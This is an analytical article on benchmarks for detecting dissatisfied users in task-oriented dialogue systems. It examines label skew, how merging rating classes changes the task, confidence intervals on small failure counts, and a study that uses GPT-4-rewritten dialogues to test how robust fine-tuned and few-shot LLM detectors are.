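Combining the annotators' ratings hides some dissatisfaction too. At least three people rated each item, and a fourth checked it if all three disagreed. The *uss-ratings-dataset*, a repackaged version of the English conversations, lists the individual scores with their mean and mode (the most common score). The counts in the table appear to be modes. If two annotators give a turn a 3 and one gives it a 2, the mode is 3 and the turn isn't counted as dissatisfied. Agreement was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa (kappa for more than two raters) of 0.574, so such splits must be common. Sun and colleagues also removed the ratings of annotators who were inconsistent with the others.

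Another cause is how the conversations were produced. MultiWOZ is named after the Wizard-of-Oz method, in which one person plays the user and another plays the system. Such conversations rarely go badly wrong, because the user is working through an assigned goal rather than planning a real trip, and the person playing the system understands ordinary language. But this cannot be the main cause in every dataset, since JDDC comes from real customers and only 9.1% of its ratings are below 3.

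CCPE is the exception, with a failure share of 21.6%. Only 63 of its 6,860 ratings are a 4 or a 5, so annotators rarely judged a request fully satisfied. The assistant in CCPE asks about preferences, which often leaves no request to satisfy. The high failure share may therefore come from a rating scale that fits these conversations badly rather than from a worse assistant.

These shares don't measure how often such dialogues fail in general, because Sun and colleagues sampled only conversations that an emotion classifier had marked as showing anger, disgust, fear or sadness. For JDDC, they also drew 300 chats from each of 11 transaction types, such as deliveries and invoices, regardless of how common each type was. If conversations with negative emotion fail more often, the original collections contain an even smaller share of failures than USS does.

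### How merging labels changes the task

Few researchers use all five ratings as separate classes, because some ratings are rare. As the table shows, SGD has only five turns rated 1. Sun and colleagues tested their models by ten-fold cross-validation, in which each tenth of the data serves once as the test set, so their SGD test sets contained an average of 0.5 such turns. One of their main scores was the average recall across the five classes. Across all of SGD, classifying one more of those five turns correctly raises recall for that class by 20 percentage points and the average by four.

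The two-class scheme of Abolghasemi and colleagues removes the tiny classes, but failures are still about 6% of the data. The satisfied class (3 to 5) covers everything from partial help to a perfect answer. If the 3s counted as failures, the failure share in MultiWOZ would be 94.6% instead of 5.9%.

The third scheme has three classes. *User Satisfaction Estimation with Sequential Dialogue Act Modeling in Goal-oriented Conversational Systems* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) averages the annotators' ratings for each turn and labels the turn dissatisfied if the average is below 3, neutral if it is exactly 3, and satisfied if it is above 3. *LLM-guided Plan and Retrieval* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2025) uses the same rule.

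| Classes | Rule | Dissatisfied in MultiWOZ | Constant detector | Dissatisfied in SGD | Constant detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five | one class per rating | 0.1% rated 1, 5.8% rated 2 | 88.8% | 0.04% rated 1, 5.6% rated 2 | 83.2% |
| Three | average below, at or above 3 | 27% | about 40% | 22% | 48% |
| Two | 1–2 against 3–5 | 5.9% | 94.1% | 5.6% | 94.4% |

The three-class rule produces about four times as many failures as the two-class rule from the same conversations. The extra failures are turns on which the annotators disagreed. For example, ratings of 3, 3 and 2 have a mode of 3, which counts as satisfied in the two-class scheme, but an average of 2.67, which counts as dissatisfied in the three-class scheme. About one in five MultiWOZ turns changes from satisfied to dissatisfied in this way. If a detector flags such a turn in a two-class test, the flag counts as a false alarm,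 even though at least one annotator was also dissatisfied with the turn.

These extra failures are probably milder than the ones that most annotators agreed on, so the merge changes both the number of failures and their severity. Deng and colleagues report that dissatisfied turns were generally the easiest of the three classes to identify, although milder failures might be expected to be harder to find. Their best model had an F1 on dissatisfied turns of 0.58 on MultiWOZ and 0.72 on SGD, higher than on neutral or satisfied turns. In the two-class test, by contrast, BERT missed all 40 failures in MultiWOZ.

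Part of the explanation is that models trained on three classes are given many more examples of failure, and part is that they are given more of the conversation. Deng and colleagues give their detector the user's reply to the turn, which the annotators had not read when they rated that turn. Kim and colleagues do the same, and one of the cues their method found for dissatisfaction is that the user "declines with 'No'". The detectors that Abolghasemi and colleagues tested did not have the user's reply. A score from a three-class paper therefore does not show how well the same model would do in a two-class test, even on the same conversations.

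### What a few dozen failures can show

In a test set of 851 turns, recall on failures depends only on the 40 that failed. Judging by the scores that Abolghasemi and colleagues report, ASAP, a satisfaction estimator from 2023, caught 19 of them. That is a recall of 47.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 32% to 64%.

The next table shows how the uncertainty depends on the number of failures. The limits for "none" and "all" are one-sided 95% confidence limits, and the ranges for "half" are two-sided 95% intervals.

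| Failures in the test set | Detector catches none | Catches half | Catches all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | recall below 26% | 19% to 81% | recall above 74% |
| 40 | below 7.2% | 34% to 66% | above 92.8% |
| 76 | below 3.9% | 38% to 62% | above 96.1% |
| 400 | below 0.7% | 45% to 55% | above 99.3% |

If a detector's true recall is r, it misses all n failures with probability (1 − r)ⁿ. The limit for "none" is the recall at which this probability falls to 5%, which is roughly 3/n. For 40 failures, it is 7.2%. The limit for "all" is 100% minus the limit for "none".

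Forty failures are enough to show that a detector misses nearly all failures. BERT caught none of the 40, which would have only about a 1.5% chance of happening if its true recall were even 10%. But 40 failures are far too few to choose between two mediocre detectors. Detectors with recalls of 50% and 60% would catch 20 and 24 on average, and chance could easily produce or reverse a gap that small.

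Telling 50% recall from 60% takes about 390 failures per detector if the two detectors run on separate test sets. That many failures gives an 80% chance of a statistically significant difference at the 5% level. At the MultiWOZ test set's 4.7% failure rate, this requires about 8,300 labelled turns per detector. Running both detectors on the same failures usually takes fewer, because failures that both catch or both miss add no noise to the comparison. About 155 failures are enough if the detectors disagree on 20% of them, but about 390 are still needed if their mistakes are unrelated, because they then disagree on half.

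Checking one detector against a fixed target takes fewer failures. About 194 are needed to show that a detector with 60% recall exceeds a required 50%.

These calculations somewhat understate the uncertainty because they treat every failure as independent. Several failed turns can come from the same conversation, where a system that misunderstood the user once may keep making the same mistake, so 40 failed turns may provide less evidence than 40 independent failures. An evaluator can account for this by resampling whole conversations when computing the interval, but the interval still won't include uncertainty about the labels.

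The false-alarm rate is much less uncertain. If a detector wrongly flags 5% of the 811 acceptable turns, the interval around that rate is about 1.5 points on either side. Nearly all the uncertainty in balanced accuracy comes from the small number of failures. Adding failures to a test set like this one would therefore help far more than labelling more acceptable turns, which would make almost no difference.

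### How later papers report their scores

Researchers have known about the skew from the start. Sun and colleagues repeated examples with ratings other than 3 in the training data to give them more weight, and reported F1 on the dissatisfied class because most turns were satisfactory. Later papers differ in how much they report about that class.

| | Classes | Score for dissatisfied turns | Constant baseline | Intervals or tests |
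|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sun and colleagues | five, and two for F1 | F1 | no | no |
| Deng and colleagues | three | F1, in an appendix | no | significance tests |
| Abolghasemi and colleagues | two | recall, as a graph | no | no |
| Kim and colleagues | three | none in the main results | no | none in the main results |

A constant baseline would have helped readers of the 2021 results. A detector that flags everything has an F1 of 2π/(1 + π), as given in the previous section. On SGD, that is 0.106, higher than the 0.086 scored by the best of the seven models that Sun and colleagues tested. On CCPE, it is 0.355, and the best model scored 0.274. The best models did only slightly better than the baseline on JDDC (0.185 against 0.166) and ReDial (0.125 against 0.117), and much better only on MultiWOZ (0.238 against 0.111).

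A missing baseline does less harm with three classes, because no class makes up much more than half of the data, but it still matters for the weaker models. HAN, a neural network that Deng and colleagues used for comparison, had an accuracy of 39.0% on MultiWOZ, 47.7% on SGD and 46.3% on ReDial. The largest classes in those datasets make up about 39%, 48% and 51% of the data, so always guessing the largest class would have done about as well or better. HAN had still learned something, since its average recall over the three classes was between 37% and 45%, compared with 33.3% for a detector that always guesses the same class.

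The significance tests in the same paper compare the new model with the best earlier one. They help rule out chance as the reason for its lead, but they do not give an uncertainty range for its recall on dissatisfied turns.

Kim and colleagues report accuracy and macro-averaged precision, recall and F1 for their system, PRAISE. It clearly beats a constant detector, with an accuracy of 60.3% on MultiWOZ, where the largest class makes up 40.4%. It is much less clear how many dissatisfied turns PRAISE finds, because the results have no column for recall on those turns. Average recall over the three classes was 59.8%. If the test set has the same mix of classes as the full dataset, the accuracy and average recall are consistent with a recall on dissatisfied turns anywhere from about 31% to 94%. The averages for precision and F1 rule out the top of that range, but 31% remains possible.

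*PAIRSAT* (Fainman, Solomon and Mokryn, 2025) predicts satisfaction as a number on a continuous scale. Its model learns from satisfaction labels and from pairs of responses where a user preferred one to the other. Recall on failures can't be calculated for such a model until someone chooses a score below which a turn counts as failed. According to the notes with the *PAIRSAT* code, its metrics and prepared data come from ASAP, which suggests that it uses the same averaged scores as Kim and colleagues.

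*Minority-Aware Satisfaction Estimation in Dialogue Systems via Preference-Adaptive Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Pang and Kawahara, 2025) reports results by class most fully, but on a different dataset. It uses 1,300 conversations in which people seeking emotional support rated the messages they received. Ratings of 3 or lower count as low satisfaction, whereas Abolghasemi and colleagues count a 3 as satisfied. ("Minority" in the title refers to users who give high ratings less often than most, not to the rarer label.) The main results include F1 for low and high satisfaction and the macro and weighted averages, but no confidence intervals and no baseline that always predicts the same label.

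Those four scores imply that about 18% of the ratings in the test set were low. A detector that always predicts high satisfaction would then have a weighted F1 of about 0.74, better than the 0.71 of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model that Fu and colleagues fine-tuned for the task. A detector that always predicts low satisfaction would have an F1 of about 0.31 on the low class, higher than the fine-tuned models without reinforcement learning, which scored between 0.18 and 0.30.

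The separate scores also reverse the ranking of two of the models. GPT-4.1-mini, with a plain instruction and no training on the task, had the highest F1 on low satisfaction in the main results, 0.40, while the best version of Fu and colleagues' method had 0.36. On weighted F1, GPT-4.1-mini scored 0.62 and Fu and colleagues' method scored 0.77, so a team that wanted to find unhappy users and looked only at that average would have chosen the model that was worse at it.

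## A controlled test: adding dissatisfied dialogues to two benchmarks

The MultiWOZ and SGD test sets contain too few failures to separate mediocre detectors, and collecting and labelling more dialogues is slow and expensive. Abolghasemi and colleagues instead had GPT-4, a 2023 OpenAI model, edit acceptable dialogues from the two test sets into failures. People checked the results, and four detectors then labelled the original and edited dialogues. The two detectors that were most accurate on the original sets were the least accurate once the edited dialogues were added.

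### Rewriting the last reply

GPT-4 read a whole dialogue and replaced only the system's final reply. If that reply had met the user's request, GPT-4 had to write one that failed to understand or meet it. If the reply had failed, GPT-4 had to write one that succeeded. Abolghasemi and colleagues print the full prompt, which includes an example of each change. In the example of a failure turned into a success, a system that had said its restaurant search was down recommends a Chinese restaurant instead. In the other example, a system that had confirmed there was bike parking at a station now says it has no information about it.

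In one published example, a user wants a guesthouse with free parking, and the system suggests the Acorn guest house. The user asks about kitchen equipment, then tries to book four nights for four people, but the system replies that the Acorn is unavailable at that time. The user then asks whether the Acorn has any restrictions on young children. In the original dialogue, the system answers that children are welcome, and the turn counts as satisfied. In GPT-4's version, the system says it isn't sure about the policy and offers to look for a guesthouse that suits families better. The turn is now a failure because the system didn't answer the user's simple question.

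An example in the other direction ends with a user asking for two nights at the Hamilton Lodge for six people. The original system could not make the booking, but GPT-4's system confirms it for the right number of guests and the right day, which it took from earlier in the conversation.

Abolghasemi and colleagues call such a rewrite a counterfactual, meaning the same dialogue as it would have been with a different reply. Because the two versions have the same topic, user and history, a detector has to judge the last reply to tell them apart. If the failures were collected separately, they might be longer than the acceptable dialogues, or mostly about trains, and a detector could score well by picking up on those differences.

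### Which rewrites people accepted

GPT-4 often failed to change the label. Two annotators read each rewritten dialogue and marked it satisfied or dissatisfied, and a third decided when they disagreed. Abolghasemi and colleagues kept only the rewrites whose label had changed.

| Original dialogue | MultiWOZ: rewrites that flipped | SGD: rewrites that flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfied | 524 of 811 (64.6%) | 731 of 848 (86.2%) |
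| Dissatisfied | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 11 of 76 (14.5%) |
| All | 543 of 851 (63.8%) | 742 of 924 (80.3%) |

Abolghasemi and colleagues infer that GPT-4 is better at writing bad replies than good ones. The gap is very large on SGD and modest on MultiWOZ, where it could be partly due to chance because there were only 40 dissatisfied dialogues to rewrite. Bad replies are probably easier to write because a refusal is a bad reply to almost any request, while a good reply has to give the user what they specifically asked for.

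Even so, annotators found 287 of the intended failures in MultiWOZ acceptable. The rating scale helps explain this, since a reply that partly meets the request counts as satisfied. Dropping these rewrites was necessary to keep the labels correct, but it left only the new failures that GPT-4 had made plain enough for the annotators to notice.

The accepted rewrites form a second test set for each benchmark, and adding them to the originals gives a third.

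| Test set | Satisfied | Dissatisfied | Failure share |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiWOZ, original | 811 | 40 | 4.7% |
| MultiWOZ, rewritten | 19 | 524 | 96.5% |
| MultiWOZ, mixed | 830 | 564 | 40.5% |
| SGD, original | 848 | 76 | 8.2% |
| SGD, rewritten | 11 | 731 | 98.5% |
| SGD, mixed | 859 | 807 | 48.4% |

The rewritten sets are even more skewed than the originals, in the opposite direction, and only the mixed sets are close to balanced.

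### How good the new labels are

The two annotators agreed well about satisfaction, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.84 on MultiWOZ and 0.86 on SGD. The people who rated the original dialogues had agreed less, but they chose from five ratings instead of two. Abolghasemi and colleagues mixed original dialogues with the rewritten ones so that the annotators could not get used to seeing only edited text.

The annotators also judged whether each new reply was coherent, meaning that it fitted the conversation. A reply about a restaurant would be incoherent if the user had asked for a hotel. Coherence matters because a detector could flag an incoherent reply for being out of place, without detecting that the request had gone unmet. Nearly all replies were coherent, and kappa is unreliable when one label is so common, so Abolghasemi and colleagues report raw agreement instead, which was 97.6% on MultiWOZ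 and 95.2% on SGD.

But with labels this skewed, two annotators could agree 97.6% of the time and never call the same reply incoherent. Both annotators rarely used that label, which suggests that few replies were incoherent, but the coherence figures are not evidence that the annotators could recognise an incoherent reply. The satisfaction labels are better supported, even though their raw agreement was probably lower. The flip rates imply that about 64% of the MultiWOZ rewrites were dissatisfying, and with that mix of labels a kappa of 0.84 corresponds to raw agreement of about 93%.

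The mixed sets also combine labels from two groups of people. Annotators working for Sun and colleagues in 2021 rated the original dialogues on a five-point scale, while the new annotators gave the rewrites one of two labels. Both groups followed nearly the same guidelines, but the new group may have been more or less likely to call a reply dissatisfying. The original dialogues in the annotation pool could have shown whether it was, because both groups labelled them, but Abolghasemi and colleagues do not report how often the two groups agreed.

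### The four detectors

Two of the detectors were fine-tuned on thousands of labelled turns. One was BERT, set up as Sun and colleagues had used it. The MultiWOZ training data contained 6,315 satisfied and 431 dissatisfied turns, and the SGD training data contained 6,985 and 492, so dissatisfied turns made up between 6% and 7% of each.

The other was ASAP, from *Modeling User Satisfaction Dynamics in Dialogue via Hawkes Process* (Ye, Hu and Yilmaz, 2023). A Hawkes process is a statistical model in which each event changes the probability of later ones, as an earthquake makes aftershocks more likely. ASAP treats the user's satisfaction at each turn as an event in such a process, so its estimate for the current turn depends on its estimates for earlier turns as well as on the text.

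Ye and colleagues motivate this with the example of a system that asks for information the user gave two turns earlier, which looks reasonable by itself. On SGD and ReDial, ASAP did better with the Hawkes component than without it. Using three satisfaction classes, it was 56.3% accurate on MultiWOZ and 64.5% on SGD, ahead of every earlier method they compared. That version also read the user's answer to each system reply, which Abolghasemi and colleagues withheld.

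The remaining two detectors were Zephyr-7b-beta and Mistral-7B-Instruct, open LLMs with about seven billion parameters each. Neither was trained on the task. Their few-shot prompt defined the two labels and gave one satisfied and one dissatisfied example dialogue, followed by the dialogue to label. Hu, Feng and colleagues had reported in 2023 that ChatGPT, prompted this way, predicted satisfaction about as well as fine-tuned models, and Abolghasemi and colleagues wanted to know whether open models could do the same.

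Half of the examples in the few-shot prompt were failures, so the LLMs saw a balanced set. The prompt also defined a dissatisfied user in almost the same words as GPT-4's instructions for writing the rewritten failures. This overlap is natural because both prompts follow the original rating guidelines, but it may have made the rewritten failures easier for the LLMs to recognise than ordinary ones.

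### Scores on the three sets

The tables give each detector's accuracy and, in brackets, its balanced accuracy, which the study calls macro-averaged recall. The first row of each table shows a constant detector that passes every dialogue.

| MultiWOZ | Original | Rewritten | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 95.3% (50.0%) | 3.5% (50.0%) | 59.5% (50.0%) |
| BERT | 95.3% (50.0%) | 3.5% (50.0%) | 59.5% (50.0%) |
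| ASAP | 94.9% (72.4%) | 4.2% (25.0%) | 59.6% (51.0%) |
| Zephyr | 73.8% (56.5%) | 89.0% (91.7%) | 79.7% (80.6%) |
| Mistral | 80.1% (56.3%) | 82.3% (88.3%) | 81.0% (80.5%) |

| SGD | Original | Rewritten | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passes everything | 91.8% (50.0%) | 1.5% (50.0%) | 51.6% (50.0%) |
| BERT | 91.3% (49.8%) | 2.8% (50.7%) | 51.9% (50.4%) |
| ASAP | 92.1% (63.4%) | 5.0% (42.8%) | 53.3% (51.9%) |
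| Zephyr | 84.6% (52.7%) | 83.7% (91.7%) | 84.2% (84.0%) |
| Mistral | 87.0% (53.4%) | 73.7% (86.7%) | 81.1% (80.7%) |

A developer choosing by accuracy on the original sets would reject both LLMs. Yet the LLMs beat ASAP on the mixed sets, by at least 20 points for MultiWOZ and about 28 to 31 points for SGD.

BERT's scores on MultiWOZ are the same as the constant detector's on all three sets. Its accuracy fell by 36 points even though it passed every dialogue both before and after the dissatisfied ones were added. ASAP, by contrast, had a balanced accuracy of 72.4% on the original MultiWOZ dialogues, well above the 50% of a constant detector, but it lost nearly all of that advantage on the mixed set.

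Abolghasemi and colleagues describe the LLMs' performance on the original and rewritten sets as comparable. That is fair for accuracy on SGD, at least for Zephyr, but not for balanced accuracy. Both LLMs had a balanced accuracy between 52% and 57% on the original sets, barely better than a constant detector, and between 86% and 92% on the rewritten sets. Balanced accuracy does not depend on the share of failures, so a higher share cannot by itself produce that improvement. This suggests that the rewritten failures are of a kind that LLMs detect more easily.

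However, balanced accuracy is unreliable on the rewritten sets because half of the score comes from the satisfied dialogues, and there are only 19 in MultiWOZ and 11 in SGD. One more correct label among the 11 raises the SGD score by 4.5 points. The mixed sets don't have this problem because each contains more than 800 satisfied dialogues and more than 500 dissatisfied ones.

### Raising the failure share in steps

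Abolghasemi and colleagues also added the rewritten failures in steps, raising the share of failures from about 5% in the original test set to around 40%, five percentage points at a time. At each step they measured macro-averaged precision, recall and F1, and separately measured recall on failures.

As the share of dissatisfied dialogues grew, BERT and ASAP got steadily worse on the averaged scores, and the LLMs got better. Scores on the mixed MultiWOZ set, where 40.5% of the dialogues are dissatisfied, show roughly where these trends end. ASAP's macro-F1 fell from 0.72 on the original dialogues to 0.42 on the mixed set, while Zephyr's rose from 0.48 to 0.79.

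BERT had lower recall on failures than both LLMs on MultiWOZ from the start. Where a fine-tuned detector began ahead, the LLMs caught up when the failure share rose only slightly, from about 5% to 10%. Abolghasemi and colleagues consider this the most important result for deployment, because a service has to find unhappy users before it can help them.

Reaching a 10% share of failures on MultiWOZ takes about 50 rewritten failures on top of the 40 originals, so GPT-4 wrote more than half of the failures at the first step. At 40%, it wrote about 500 of 541. Each step therefore changes both the number and the kind of failures.

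### Judging both versions of a dialogue

A separate test pairs each rewrite with its original, which has the same history but the opposite label. A detector can label both correctly only if it takes the last reply into account, because one that uses only the earlier turns gives both the same label and gets exactly one right.

Abolghasemi and colleagues score this with the Jaccard index. They count the dialogues for which the detector labels both versions correctly and divide by the number for which it labels at least one correctly. A detector that always gives the same label never gets both versions right, so it scores 0. A detector that labels each version by a coin toss gets both right a quarter of the time and at least one right three quarters of the time, so it scores about 0.33.

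| | MultiWOZ | SGD |
|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| ASAP | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Zephyr | 0.73 | 0.75 |
| Mistral | 0.63 | 0.66 |

The table uses the best versions of BERT and ASAP, and both still score far below random guessing. This is because they nearly always gave the two versions of a dialogue the same label, even though one ended with a helpful reply and the other with a useless one.

This is the most informative comparison in the study because each pair contains one acceptable dialogue and one failure, so skew cannot favour either label. Mistral was more accurate on both original sets, but Zephyr did better on the pairs. Oddly, the index leaves out pairs for which the detector gets both versions wrong. A detector that got both right in 10 pairs out of 100, one right in 10 and neither right in 80 would score 0.5.

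### The authors' conclusion

Abolghasemi and colleagues conclude that few-shot LLMs are more robust than fine-tuned detectors to an increase in dissatisfied dialogues in a test set. They attribute the difference to BERT and ASAP having been trained on many satisfied dialogues and few dissatisfied ones. Abolghasemi's doctoral thesis, *Evaluation of bias and robustness in search and conversational systems* (2026), reprints the study and draws the same conclusion from the same numbers.

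The ranking of models is out of date. Zephyr, Mistral and ASAP all date from 2023, and nobody choosing a detector today would choose among these four. The study also covers only single turns in English dialogues about tasks such as bookings. It is still useful for its design and for showing that a test set with 40 failures can rank detectors in the wrong order for a team that needs to find failures.

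Later results on the same two collections also suggest that few-shot LLMs do not always do better when failures are common. Kim and colleagues used the three-class labels, under which roughly a quarter of turns count as dissatisfied without any rewriting. They gave three examples to GPT-4, a much stronger model than Zephyr or Mistral, and compared it with ASAP.

| | MultiWOZ: accuracy | MultiWOZ: average recall | SGD: accuracy | SGD: average recall |
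|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 56.6% | 54.9% | 64.4% | 62.5% |
| GPT-4, three examples | 45.8% | 45.4% | 52.8% | 43.3% |

The fine-tuned detector did clearly better on both. This isn't a clean test of the earlier claim, because ASAP was trained on data with the same mix of labels as the test set, both detectors had access to the user's answer, and the averages include neutral turns. But if a higher share of failures were enough to favour few-shot LLMs over fine-tuned detectors, these results should show some sign of it. ASAP's advantage is instead consistent with Abolghasemi and colleagues' explanation that fine-tuned detectors fail when their training data contains too few failures.

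### Repeating the failures in training

Abolghasemi and colleagues tried upsampling, the simplest remedy for skewed training data, by repeating the dissatisfied training turns. They tested factors from 10 to 50 and reported the two that worked best, 10 and 20. Failures make up about 41% of the training data with 10 copies of each and about 58% with 20 copies. The detector still learns from the same 431 or 492 failures.

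| | Original: accuracy | Original: balanced accuracy | Rewritten: accuracy | Mixed: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiWOZ** | | | | |
| BERT | 95.3% | 50.0% | 3.5% | 59.5% |
| BERT, 10 copies | 93.9% | 57.6% | 8.7% | 60.7% |
| BERT, 20 copies | 92.4% | 54.4% | 12.3% | 61.2% |
| ASAP | 94.9% | 72.4% | 4.2% | 59.6% |
| ASAP, 10 copies | 93.3% | 69.2% | 6.6% | 60.8% |
| ASAP, 20 copies | 91.0% | 70.3% | 9.9% | 59.4% |
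| **SGD** | | | | |
| BERT | 91.3% | 49.8% | 2.8% | 51.9% |
| BERT, 10 copies | 83.5% | 62.9% | 21.4% | 55.9% |
| BERT, 20 copies | 89.7% | 54.3% | 4.2% | 51.6% |
| ASAP | 92.1% | 63.4% | 5.0% | 53.3% |
| ASAP, 10 copies | 86.1% | 75.7% | 16.4% | 53.4% |
| ASAP, 20 copies | 86.6% | 76.5% | 12.7% | 53.7% |

On the original SGD dialogues, upsampling with 20 copies raised ASAP's balanced accuracy by 13 points but lowered its accuracy by five to six, because ASAP found many more of the failures and also raised more false alarms. A developer who watched only accuracy would have thought the model had got worse. Ten copies raised BERT's balanced accuracy by a similar amount, but most of that gain disappeared with 20.

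On the original MultiWOZ dialogues, BERT's balanced accuracy rose by up to eight points, while its accuracy fell by one to three points. ASAP's scores fell on both measures. Its drop in balanced accuracy is small and could be noise, because with only 40 failed dialogues, each one missed lowers that score by 1.25 points.

Upsampling barely improved detection of the rewritten failures. On MultiWOZ, accuracy kept rising with more copies but reached only 12.3%. On SGD, ten copies worked better than 20 for both detectors, and the best result was BERT's 21.4%. Accuracy on the mixed sets rose by four points at most. Abolghasemi and colleagues also tried the opposite, removing satisfied turns from the training data, but left out the results because they were weak.

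They take this as a sign that fine-tuned detectors need new examples of failure, not just more copies of the old ones. The results fit that reading, but they could also mean that the failures in the rewrites look unlike anything in the training data. Upsampling clearly improved ASAP on SGD's own failures, so it can correct a bias towards the majority label, but it had little effect on the rewrites. If the rewrites are that different, adding more failures of the old kind would not help much either.

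The obvious experiment is to train a detector on GPT-4's rewrites and test it on ordinary failures. The original study used the generated dialogues only for testing, and Abolghasemi lists training on them as future work in the 2026 thesis. Saito and colleagues, who study ChatGPT users, deal with the scarcity of failures differently. They treat dissatisfied messages as anomalies, or departures from what users normally write.

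The closest evidence on training with rewrites comes from another task, judging what a review says about one aspect of a product or service. *Constraint-Aware Counterfactual Editing for Aspect-Based Sentiment Analysis* (2026) reports that a model trained on ordinary reviews scored 62.8% on pairs of original and edited texts. Adding edited texts to its training data raised this to 68.7% when an LLM wrote them from a plain prompt, and to 74.6% when a further step checked each edit. Accuracy on ordinary reviews rose much less, from 87.2% to 88.4%. If satisfaction detectors behave the same way, training on rewrites would improve their scores on other rewrites more than their detection of the failures real users run into.

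## Whether the number or the kind of failures caused the drop

One check separates the effect of having more failures in a test set from the effect of having different kinds of failures. If only the failure share π changes, a detector's recall on failures r and false-alarm rate f stay the same, so its accuracy is πr + (1 − π)(1 − f), a straight line in π. If the measured accuracy differs from this line by more than chance allows, the added failures differ from the old ones in a way that affects detection.

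The effects of the number and kind of failures varied across the four detectors that Abolghasemi and colleagues tested. The number of failures explains all of BERT's drop on MultiWOZ but only about half of ASAP's. Based on the number alone, the two LLMs should have lost accuracy on both benchmarks, but they kept nearly all of it or gained some because the new failures were much easier for them to detect.

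### When recall should stay fixed

The test assumes that failures can become more common without changing in kind. Researchers have argued about how often that happens. Fawcett and Flach (2005), in *A Response to Webb and Ting's On the Application of ROC Analysis*, defend the assumption for cases where the class produces the evidence used to detect it. When an infection spreads, for example, patients have the same symptoms as before, so a diagnosis based on symptoms should catch the same fraction of them.

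They accept that the assumption is doubtful when the evidence causes the class. Dialogue is closer to this case because bad replies cause dissatisfaction. If a larger share of a service's conversations fail, its replies have probably changed, and the detector's recall may change too.

Fawcett and Flach also describe an exception that closely fits the rewritten test sets. Phone fraudsters may include several groups that behave differently. If one group grows faster than the others, overall recall on fraud changes, even though no group has changed its behaviour. The mixed MultiWOZ set has two such groups, the 40 original failures and the 524 that GPT-4 wrote. Recall on the whole set is the average of the detector's recall on each group, weighted by size, so recall on GPT-4's failures gets 93% of the weight.

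*Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a review of benchmarks for detecting false statements by LLMs, calls errors natural if they arise in ordinary use and synthetic if they are created for the test. It warns that a detector's performance on synthetic errors may not carry over to natural ones. By these definitions, the original failures are natural and those GPT-4 generated are synthetic.

### Recovering the counts

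Abolghasemi and colleagues do not report how many failures of each kind a detector caught, but their accuracy and balanced accuracy together determine it. Let c be the number of failures caught and p the number of acceptable dialogues passed, in a set with F failures and A acceptable dialogues. Then:

c + p = accuracy × (F + A)

c/F + p/A = 2 × balanced accuracy

On the original MultiWOZ set, ASAP's accuracy was 94.95%, so it labelled 808 of 851 dialogues correctly. Substituting p = 808 − c and the balanced accuracy of 72.39% into the second equation gives c = 19 and p = 789. ASAP therefore caught 19 of the 40 failures and raised 22 false alarms.

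The same calculation gives the other counts below. They are a recalculation from the published scores, not figures that Abolghasemi and colleagues give.

| | False alarms on original dialogues | Natural failures caught | Synthetic failures caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiWOZ** | | | |
| BERT | 0 of 811 | 0 of 40 | 0 of 524 |
| ASAP | 22 of 811 (2.7%) | 19 of 40 (47.5%) | 14 of 524 (2.7%) |
| Zephyr | 198 of 811 (24.4%) | 15 of 40 (37.5%) | 465 of 524 (88.7%) |
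| Mistral | 141 of 811 (17.4%) | 12 of 40 (30.0%) | 429 of 524 (81.9%) |
| **SGD** | | | |
| BERT | 4 of 848 (0.5%) | 0 of 76 | 10 of 731 (1.4%) |
| ASAP | 19 of 848 (2.2%) | 22 of 76 (28.9%) | 28 of 731 (3.8%) |
| Zephyr | 77 of 848 (9.1%) | 11 of 76 (14.5%) | 610 of 731 (83.4%) |
| Mistral | 54 of 848 (6.4%) | 10 of 76 (13.2%) | 536 of 731 (73.3%) |

The published precision scores confirm these counts, which were calculated without them. ASAP flagged 41 dialogues in the original MultiWOZ set, 19 of them correctly (46.3%), and passed 810, of which 789 were acceptable (97.4%). The average of these two percentages is 71.87%, which matches the published figure exactly. Every other row also matches, and so does every detector's accuracy on the mixed sets.

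ASAP's recall drops sharply on the synthetic failures, while the recall of both LLMs more than doubles on MultiWOZ and rises more than fivefold on SGD. A change in only the number of failures could not have caused either result.

### Accuracy if recall had not changed

The next table compares each detector's accuracy on the mixed sets with the accuracy it would have had if the added failures had been like the original ones.

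| | Original set | Mixed set, same recall and false-alarm rate | Mixed set, actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| **MultiWOZ** | | | |
| BERT | 95.3% | 59.5% | 59.5% |
| ASAP | 94.9% | 77.1% | 59.6% |
| Zephyr | 73.8% | 60.2% | 79.7% |
| Mistral | 80.1% | 61.3% | 81.0% |
| **SGD** | | | |
| BERT | 91.3% | 51.3% | 51.9% |
| ASAP | 92.1% | 64.4% | 53.3% |
| Zephyr | 84.6% | 53.9% | 84.2% |
| Mistral | 87.0% | 54.7% | 81.1% |

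ASAP's accuracy fell 35 points on MultiWOZ. The higher share of failures accounts for about 18 of those points, and the kind of failures added accounts for the other 17 or so. On SGD, the higher share accounts for about 28 of the 39 points lost. The MultiWOZ estimate depends on only 40 natural failures. But even if ASAP's true recall on such failures were 32%, the bottom of the confidence interval, its accuracy on the mixed set would be about 71%, well above the actual 59.6%.

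Zephyr's accuracy on SGD fell only from 84.6% to 84.2% because two large effects nearly cancelled out, not because Zephyr was robust. The higher share of failures alone would have lowered its accuracy by about 31 points, but GPT-4's failures were so much easier for Zephyr to detect that it regained almost all of them.

The ranking reversed entirely because of the new failures. When the original MultiWOZ dialogues are weighted so that failures count for half, ASAP still leads Zephyr, 72.4% to 56.5%. On SGD, ASAP leads 63.4% to 52.7%. Each lead is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. On both benchmarks, ASAP also caught more natural failures than either LLM and raised fewer false alarms, so at those rates it would stay ahead at any share of failures.

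The experiment that raised the failure share in steps shows the same thing. If only the share had changed, recall on failures would have stayed level apart from noise. But at the first step on MultiWOZ, where failures make up 10% of the conversations, more than half of them already come from GPT-4. Based on the recalls in the first table, ASAP's overall recall would fall from 47.5% to about 23% at that step, while Zephyr's would rise from 37.5% to about 66%. This is why the LLMs overtake ASAP so early.

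BERT's score on MultiWOZ fell from 95.3% on the original set to 3.5% on the rewritten one solely because the share of failures rose, since BERT never flagged anything. Its balanced accuracy of 50% on the original set had already shown that weakness.
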